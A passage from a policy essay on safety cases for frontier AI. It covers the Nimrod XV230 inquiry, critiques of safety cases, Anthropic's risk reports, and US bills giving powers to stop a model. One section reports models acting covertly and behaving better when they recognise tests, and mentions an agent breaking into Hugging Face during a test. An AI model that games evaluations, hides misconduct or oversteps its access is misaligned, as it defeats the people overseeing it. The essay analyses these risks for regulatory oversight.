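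Finally, the reviewer asks who looked for the defeaters, how long they had, what Alder let them see and who paid them. An empty list means little if the people who wrote the safety case drew it up shortly before finishing it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems in safety cases and another on the faults that a public inquiry found after the loss of an RAF aircraft.

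### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, and seeped into a bay containing a pipe full of very hot air. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve and the pipe were both working as designed.

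BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The safety case stated that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. It also stated that the hot-air pipe was used only when the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning. It relied on insulation around the pipes, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. A reviewer could have corrected most of these errors by looking inside an aircraft with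 one of its maintenance engineers.

The Military Aviation Authority recounts that BAE Systems' reports left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. An extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes how, at handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards were open or unclassified. QinetiQ's representatives also attended those meetings and were falsely reassured.

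Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the underlying fault was that every organisation involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a record of something they thought they already knew.

A simple calculation would have cast doubt on that assumption. If a fleet has a yearly chance p of a particular kind of fire, the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. Thirty years without such a fire could therefore rule out a yearly chance of 20%, but not one of 5%. By the same 5% cutoff, an AI developer that has gone three years without a given kind of accident can rule out only a yearly chance above about 63%.

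Haddon-Cave also found faults common to many military safety cases. Outside consultants wrote them at great length without talking to the people who flew or repaired the aircraft. Staff at the Nimrod's home base did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers has the same limitation.

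Haddon-Cave believed that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case's authors had worked with proper skill and care, so he did not conclude that safety cases were useless. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he recalled proposing that the armed forces call them "Risk Cases" instead, to discourage authors from assuming safety at the outset. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

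### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, blames the task itself for faults in safety cases. She argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The bias gets worse when engineers write the case after finishing the design, because problems are then expensive to fix. It can also spread to regulators, who read the developer's argument and begin to think like the developer instead of challenging it.

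Safety engineers debated her criticism on a mailing list in early 2014. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, one of them recalled a three-year rail project with about 50 staff, many of whom came and went. He said the safety case had helped the team to confirm that it had dealt with every hazard and to explain its work to the rail authority. He agreed about confirmation bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. It does, but there is more room for it when an inspector decides whether an argument is convincing than when he measures the thickness of a wall.

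Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the same discussion (2014) why the problem did not cripple civil aviation, where manufacturers' own engineers approve designs on the American regulator's behalf. His example looks weaker now, because after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much of the approval work to Boeing.

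Researchers at York have conceded more. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. Hawkins's method, which he designed partly in response to Leveson, is the best of the replies because it makes looking for problems part of the safety case author's job. However, it still relies on a company to look hard for reasons not to sell its own product, and a worked example about an insulin pump cannot show that the method finds more faults.

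Presuming that a model is unsafe, as Buhl and colleagues do, does not solve the problem either, because the presumption guides the safety case's reader, while its author still tries to show that the model is safe. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs comes closer to solving it, since the report's author succeeds by finding faults. A regulator could go further and require that someone other than the training team choose and pay that author.

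### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Supporters of safety cases often point to the North Sea. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents recurred there until the safety case regime began, and have since stopped. But Britain also changed the offshore regulator and accepted all of Lord Cullen's other recommendations in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Luck could also explain some of it. If a disaster happens once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in the 29 years from 1992 to 2021 is e^(−29/20), or about 23%.

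Better evidence is scarce. Sujan et al. (2016), who studied safety cases in six industries, cite work that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators. Habli et al. (2021) judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main review they found relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They dismissed other reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and nobody has compared similar projects with and without one.

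Habli and colleagues point out that the evidence for most other safety work is no better. They would rather ask whether a safety case prevents more harm than spending the same money on something else, such as detailed technical standards. They also want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, because large accidents are too rare to use as a measure. If safety cases work, for example, engineers should sometimes redesign a product after failing to write a convincing argument that it is safe.

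A legislature that requires safety cases for AI would therefore be acting on a plausible theory, because the benefit of safety cases has not been measured. A regulator could collect the missing evidence by planting ten known faults in copies of an old safety case, giving the copies to different reviewers, and counting how many faults each one finds. This would cost little and would show which kinds of reviewer are worth paying for.

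### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike an aircraft engine, may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that they acted covertly less often when they recognised a test. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

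A reviewer can calculate how much it might matter. Assume that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then:

rate in real work = rate in tests ÷ (1 − r)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate in tests | Rate in real work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4% |
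| 97% | 0.4% | about 13% |

In the last row, the training has achieved nothing outside the tests. Real models are less consistent than this, but readers still need the developer's estimate of r as well as the 0.4%.

Evaluators usually estimate r by reading the model's reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If a model stops mentioning tests, it may have stopped recognising them, or its readable reasoning may no longer reflect what influences its behaviour. Several parts of a safety case can depend on readable reasoning, including the claim that monitors would catch misconduct. A reviewer should mark each part that does, because a single discovery that the reasoning is misleading could undermine them all.

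Developers also use AI models to grade the behaviour of other models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the models Anthropic used as judges were very similar to the one under assessment. A judge with the same blind spots as the model will miss the same faults, so a good grade from it is weaker evidence than one from a less similar judge.

### Hidden evidence and late discoveries

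A reviewer cannot inspect a model's safeguards as easily as the inside of an aircraft. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its filters against biological and chemical weapons to some traffic from contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Any safety case that assumed the filters covered all of Anthropic's traffic would have contained the same kind of error as the Nimrod safety case, which relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist. Outsiders had little chance of discovering the error. A reviewer should ask for logs that show the filters running on dates she chooses.

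Some faults appear only under a different kind of test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity", and credits the evaluation with prompting changes throughout Anthropic's own assessment. People also keep finding new uses for a model after its release. A reviewer should therefore treat a list of capabilities as a record of what testers have got the model to do so far, and ask what they would have tried with more time.

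People who agree on the evidence may still describe the risk differently. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. That choice was prudent, but the same arguments can apparently support either word, so a regulator would need to attach numbers or observable conditions to the words before using them as a legal limit.

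### "Clear, Compelling Arguments"

AI researchers recommend safety cases partly because nuclear operators and aircraft makers already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins and colleagues, March 2026) argues that this reason holds only if AI developers also adopt the methods those industries use. If developers merely present some evidence before a release, the paper argues, the experience of other industries is irrelevant and developers should call the document something else.

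Feakins and colleagues find the neglect of hazards especially troubling. Safety engineers list hazards at the start and log what they have done about each one. They try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its likelihood or severity. A risk owner must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The AI literature often starts instead with a catastrophe above some threshold of deaths or dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. A safety engineer would log the goal as a hazard early, while the company could still change the training.

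They also answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that writing safety cases distorts people's judgement (he calls this bad "epistemic effects") and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that he is describing "paper safety", and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice. But if the law required safety cases, companies would write them under pressure to release a model, and a clear idea of their purpose may not be enough to make them good. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the purpose of safety cases was clearly defined, but that there was little practical guidance on how to write one.

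Their appeal to other industries is weaker than it looks. One co-author, Ibrahim Habli, had co-written the 2021 paper that found so little evidence of the value of safety cases in those industries. Even if AI developers copied the established methods faithfully, they would be using methods whose benefits nobody has measured.

The established methods are also not enough for an AI model, because safety engineers have very little experience with parts that behave better during an inspection. Feakins and colleagues describe Apollo and OpenAI's result as an implicit argument that training can reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages are rates of behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises tests could show the same fall without becoming safer.

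### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its capabilities and the results of safety tests. It also publishes risk reports, which it has described as going beyond the analysis in system cards. In February it expected to produce one every three to six months. The latest, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period to 15 July.

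The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no chapter on cyberattacks, although according to the blog post on the report, they influenced its contents more than anything else, from the misalignment rating to the security of model weights. A reviewer who had first written her own list of dangers would notice the omission at once. Anthropic's scaling policy, which determines what the report must cover, also sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

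The report's treatment of misalignment comes close to a safety case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on LessWrong, describes the report's argument on misalignment as formal and its treatment of the other subjects as less so. A reader can question a formal argument step by step, which isn't possible with a list of test results.

The evidence on automated research is thinner. Anthropic still rates that risk as low, but its models now score so highly on its best tests that the tests can no longer show how much further the models have improved. In its previous report, Anthropic called the risk very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. METR had seen some unpublished material, so the problem was not simply that Anthropic had left its best evidence out of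 the public version. METR (2026) also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned in response.

This exchange is the most encouraging evidence that outside review of AI safety arguments can work. It began with a trial in 2025, when Anthropic (2025) asked METR and an internal team to criticise a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic invited the reviewers and agreed what they would see. The blogger thezvi, who had once been sceptical of the whole exercise, discusses the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He praises the company for volunteering alarming information, on the assumption that it has not left out the worst.

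A safety case also has to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The risk report covers many models and uses, and a rating of "low" does not by itself mean that the risk is low enough. The report's timing is also wrong for a decision about a particular release. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, after the period the report covers and three weeks before the report came out.

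For Opus 5, a reader therefore has to rely on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Part of Anthropic's argument there is that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it has no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic had made a similar comparison for Opus 4.8, which it released without a new risk report because the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview's capabilities.

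Such comparisons save work, and they are reasonable when the older model has a sound safety case and the two models differ little. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task, or have weaker filters or many more users. The new model's rating also depends on the older model's rating staying correct. Three weeks after Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it raised its general rating for misalignment risk to "low". The change may have had more to do with Mythos 5 than with Fable 5, but a reviewer would have to ask Anthropic whether "very low" still applied to Opus 5.

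## Deciding what a regulator does with the safety case

The reviewer in the last section noticed that Alder's model might help a novice find and pay a skilled accomplice, a risk that Alder's safety case doesn't address. Depending on the law, Alder might have to fix the safety case before releasing the model, or it might be free to release the model immediately.

### Five ways to treat a weak case

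The lightest duty is to write the safety case and keep it on file. Alder's own engineers might spot the gap while writing, and an investigator could later learn what the company had believed. But outsiders are unlikely to read the document until an accident or a lawsuit prompts someone to ask for it.

If Alder must send the case to a regulator, an official may find the gap and ask about it, but she can't delay the release unless the law gives her a separate power to do that. The EU's Model Reports work roughly this way. Officials with no deadline for replying may also fall behind on their reading, since the companies will go ahead without waiting for a reply.

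A private auditor might find the gap sooner if the law required auditors to judge whether the safety case's argument is adequate. Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, and Alder may well have done so. An auditor who judged the argument itself would report the gap, and the law would also have to specify whether Alder must act on it.

Under an acceptance rule like the one for British offshore platforms, Alder has to wait until the regulator agrees that its case is good enough. Of the five arrangements, only this one keeps the model off the market if the regulator does nothing. It also delays companies whose cases are sound. The Health and Safety Executive took about three years to accept cases for all existing platforms, and let them run in the meantime. An AI developer would replace its models several times in that period.

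Finally, the law could leave the decision to Alder and allow a court to stop the model. This would not delay harmless models, and judges have no continuing relationship with the industry to protect. But the government would have to find and prove the danger. The gap in Alder's safety case probably wouldn't be enough proof, because a poor argument that a model is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous.

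The ratings below are rough judgements, and a law can combine several of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the case is weak | Cost | Delay | Expertise needed | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it on file | Nothing happens until someone investigates | Writing the case | None | None in government | The company judges itself |
| Developer sends it to the regulator | Officials can object, but the release goes ahead | Low | None | Enough to recognise a bad argument | Moderate, as officials rely on the company's explanations |
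| Private auditor reviews it | The auditor reports the fault, and the law decides what follows | Moderate | Days to weeks, if the review comes before release | High, in private firms | High if the developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator must accept it | The release waits | High | Weeks or months for every model | Very high, in government | Moderate to high, as officials work closely with a few firms that blame them for delays |
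| Court can stop the model | The release goes ahead unless the government persuades a judge | Low until there is a dispute | None for most models | Officials who can assemble proof, and expert witnesses | Low for judges, higher for the officials who decide whether to sue |

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Several developers already publish safety frameworks and risk assessments without a legal duty to prove anything. The main reason a legislature might still require more is that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

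In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

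That fairly describes the position of one company among several rivals. It is also a good argument for legislation, because a pause required of every developer doesn't give the least careful one the lead. The state laws would have allowed the change too, since they let a developer rewrite its framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would end this freedom. Under the blueprint, the government sets minimum standards for every framework and may never lower the margin of safety from one review to the next.

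British ministers considered a more modest remedy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government's planned legislation would make companies' voluntary agreements binding, but the legislation never appeared.

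Making the Seoul promises legally binding would stop a company from abandoning them outright. But each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and it could set one that its models would never reach. If the law also let a company loosen its threshold later, it would permit the kind of change Anthropic made. Someone outside the company would need the power to reject a threshold, and would then need to see the evidence behind it.

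### Supervision

In a post for GovAI, Peter Wills argues for giving officials both the evidence and some freedom to act on it. A statute would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on a developer's activities, safeguards and test results. They could also ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at any level, all without first opening an investigation.

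These rights would let a regulator learn about faults sooner. A supervisor at the meeting where Alder's biologists chose their laboratory tasks could have asked about accomplices while it was still easy to add that question to the trial. She would also know about models that Alder uses internally and has never announced. A regulator that waits for a finished safety case learns about those models only if the company must write safety cases for internal use.

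The arrangement also relies on supervisors' discretion. They could begin by passing good practices from one developer to another. If they became worried, they could give informal guidance, require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills expects companies to be more open if supervisors treat them more lightly for it. He also thinks supervisors could stagger the release of new capabilities so that institutions critical to public safety have time to prepare.

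He acknowledges several drawbacks. Supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, block useful products, or leave companies unsure how to comply. They may grow too deferential to an industry that can pay them far more than the government does. Their mandate may expand from catastrophes to lesser problems, and attackers will try to steal the technical secrets supervisors hold.

Paying supervisors is the easiest of these problems to solve. If a regulator assigned 20 people to each of five developers and paid each person $500,000 a year, the salaries would total $50 million a year, which a levy on the developers could easily cover. Ordinary civil service pay scales don't allow such salaries, so the legislature would have to grant an exemption. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of an American national laboratory.

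Arbitrary decisions are harder to prevent, because the flexibility that makes supervision useful also makes it hard for a court to review a supervisor's decisions. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is doubtful because it depends on whom the government manages to hire.

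A safety case would make supervision less arbitrary. If Alder has set out its claims in writing, a supervisor who wants to delay the release has to say which claim she disbelieves and why, and Alder can answer her.

### Industry bodies and private certifiers

An industry body could avoid the hiring problem because developers would fund it, as brokers fund FINRA, and it could match developers' salaries. American nuclear operators founded such a body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant, and operators take the grades seriously because another accident anywhere could close all of their plants. AI developers also have reason to fear each other's accidents, but they compete far more directly than nuclear operators do. A body they controlled would be reluctant to delay its largest contributor, and members could also use it to burden a new rival.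 A government agency would need the power to overrule it.

Private certifiers compete for developers' business, so a firm could win clients by being easy to satisfy. For years TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

ARI's blueprint has several safeguards against this. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. Verifiers would rotate between developers, and the law would restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. Once enough verifiers existed, a developer would choose one for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. The regulator would investigate any marked differences between their findings.

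ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, but the small size of the industry limits what such a cap can do. If there are five frontier developers and a verifier works equally for all of them and has no other clients, each provides 20% of its income. The cap then could not be set below 20%, and losing a fifth of its income would still hurt the verifier.

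For that reason, ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private firms only when officials certify that good ones exist. The government would always carry out some examinations in every area and decide for itself whether a framework is adequate. That order seems right, because a regulator that has never examined a model itself cannot tell whether a private firm has examined one well.

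### The American proposals

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. Several proposals would give the federal government some power over a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who reviews the developer's work | Who can stop a model | Grounds for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
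| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce, on request, and government auditors | The federal government, possibly through a court | Officials judge the model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of a catastrophe from one of three causes |
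| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a private audit with an emergency power. Every "large" developer needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. A "very large" one must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier may see unredacted records and question staff, and must report at least every six months. It can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives it a strong reason to record the problems it finds. However, nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a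 catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

Suppose a verifier reports the gap in Alder's argument. Alder has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must send its own account and the verifier's opinion to the Commerce Department. The model can stay on sale throughout. In this process, the bill penalizes a developer that misses these steps or misleads officials, but it doesn't directly penalize one that declines a recommended fix. The department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the effect of the process would depend heavily on them.

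The standard of adequacy is also weak, because a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that forecast enormous benefits from new medicines could justify a very large risk to people who might never receive them. Under ALARP, by contrast, a platform's profits don't excuse its operator from reducing a risk further.

The **Senate draft** comes closest to requiring a safety case. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Proving this would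 require the developer to connect its evidence to a claim about safety. But a company would not have to submit anything unless the secretary asked, and Reuters, whose report Business Standard carried, could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The government could also block the release of some models, a decision that companies could challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text when Stan (2026) described the talks in mid-September in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.

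**Anthropic's draft bill** gives the government less power. Politico reported on it in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the details. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

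**ARI's blueprint** is the strictest of the four. If officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model stops until they resolve the dispute. This is close to an acceptance rule, since Alder would have to answer the point about accomplices before resuming work. The blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June. The capability thresholds its leaders proposed in December would resemble an acceptance rule if a regulator had to agree that the safeguards were adequate. Without an enforcer, the developer could simply keep its safety case on file.

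A bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and is still in House committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covers, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The new version would let stronger state laws stand. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)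 reported that the full text had not appeared ten days later.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so any of these proposals would need substantial Republican support.

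### Stopping a model before or after a hearing

All four proposals would let the government stop a model in an emergency, but they differ over whether it must go to court first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order lasts 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. An emergency order under ARI's proposal also takes effect immediately, but it lapses after 72 hours unless the government has asked a court to extend it.

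In Anthropic's version, the model keeps running until a judge rules. American courts can issue a temporary order within a day when the danger is obvious, but it would seldom be obvious to a judge whether a model helps people make weapons. Copies of a stolen or downloadable model could spread while the lawyers prepared.

How much proof the law demands matters at least as much as who decides. Suppose that a release has a probability p of causing $100 billion of harm, and that a three-month delay would cost $2 billion and remove the danger. Delay is worthwhile if:

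p × $100 billion > $2 billion, or p > 2%

A judge who would act only if the harm was more likely than not would let through every model with p between 2% and 50%, even though delaying each of them would be worthwhile.

The FRONTIER Act might avoid this problem through its definitions. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". The government might therefore have to show only that a material risk exists now. That reading would make the power very broad, because a model can present such a risk for as long as it is on sale. But a judge could instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and refuse to act until a disaster was close. Legislators who want a broad power should say in the text that the harm need not be likely.

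An emergency power also does nothing about a danger that builds up slowly. If Alder's model added five in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, that would be five times the limit in its safety case, yet there might never be a week when anyone could call an attack imminent. Only a regulator that reviews the safety case itself could object.

Broad powers also carry risks. If half of Alder's $20 billion annual revenue came from one model, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the company about $1.2 billion. Officials may also use the power for other purposes. The commerce secretary is a political appointee, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever the inquiry finds, the public needs to trust whoever can order a company's main product shut down.

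The government could still intervene if the law left this power out. In June, according to CNA, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. ARI describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Anthropic's draft would prohibit any other department from suspending a model, and the FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only one federal officials could use to address an imminent catastrophic risk. Even a developer that dislikes regulation might prefer a written power subject to court review.

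The power should cover unreleased models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only for systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

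### Fines compared with revenue

A regulator that cannot stop a model has to rely mostly on fines. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* reported the company's annualized revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

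| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 0.05% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 45 days | $450 million | 0.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order for 45 days | $900 million | 1.4% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.95 billion | 3% |

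The EU calculates its fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company growing this fast would pay less than the table suggests.

Suppose repairing a safety case would delay a release by a month and cost the company a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $540 million. A fine of $1 million would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain. With a fine of $1.95 billion, waiting would be cheaper if the company thought it had more than a 28% chance of paying (540 ÷ 1,950). Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the chance of a fine would have to be higher than that to make waiting cheaper.

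Daily fines work better against a company that openly defies an order, because the amount grows until it complies, but they do little about a fault that nobody has discovered. The power to delay a release is a stronger incentive, because the company loses the revenue it hoped to gain by hurrying. Fines are still useful for punishing lies and missed deadlines, where an official can prove the breach and stopping the model would be excessive.

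### A sample clause on review and the power to stop

The following text is an invented example, and no bill contains it.

> (1) A developer must send every safety case and revision to the regulator. The regulator may inspect records, interview staff, attend meetings and test models at any stage of development. (2) For 30 days after the regulator receives a complete safety case, the developer may not release the model or use it beyond a limited internal trial. The regulator may extend this period once, by 60 days, and may reject the case with written reasons. A developer may not proceed on a rejected case. (3) If the regulator has not decided in time, the developer may proceed unless the regulator has found that the model could materially contribute to a catastrophe. Such a model needs written acceptance. (4) An outside reviewer must examine the safety case for each such model. The regulator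 chooses the reviewer and pays it from a levy on developers. (5) The regulator may order a developer to suspend or restrict a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the risk exceeds the limit in Schedule 1. The harm need not be likely. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator has applied to a court, and after 45 days unless the court has confirmed it. (6) The maximum fine for a breach is 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous year or $10 million, whichever is greater. A developer that defies an order must also pay, for each day, twice the revenue it earned from the model or $10 million, whichever is greater.

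Under paragraph 1, the regulator receives secrets that it may fail to protect, and companies may hold their frankest discussions elsewhere. The waiting period in paragraph 2 applies to harmless models too. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to Alder's revenue, a 30-day wait would cost the company about $160 million and a 90-day wait about $490 million.

Paragraph 3 lets a developer proceed if the regulator does not respond. This protects companies from delays at an understaffed office, but a dangerous model could get through if nobody had recognised the danger. Requiring written acceptance for every model would close that gap, but could halt releases whenever the regulator lost a few key staff. Officials who sign an acceptance may also be reluctant to admit later that they were wrong.

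Under paragraph 4, developers lose the right to choose a reviewer they trust with their secrets, and there may be too few qualified reviewers. The low standard of proof in paragraph 5 will lead to some mistaken orders, and 72 hours is very little time to prepare a technical case for a judge. But a longer limit would give a hostile official more time to damage a company before any court examined his reasons.

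Paragraph 6 sets a $10 million minimum because a model used only inside a company earns no revenue. For a single breach, that minimum would take a quarter of Birch's yearly income. A legislature could lower it for small companies, but that would weaken the deterrent for a company whose model may be as dangerous as Alder's.

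## How banking and other industries hold named managers responsible

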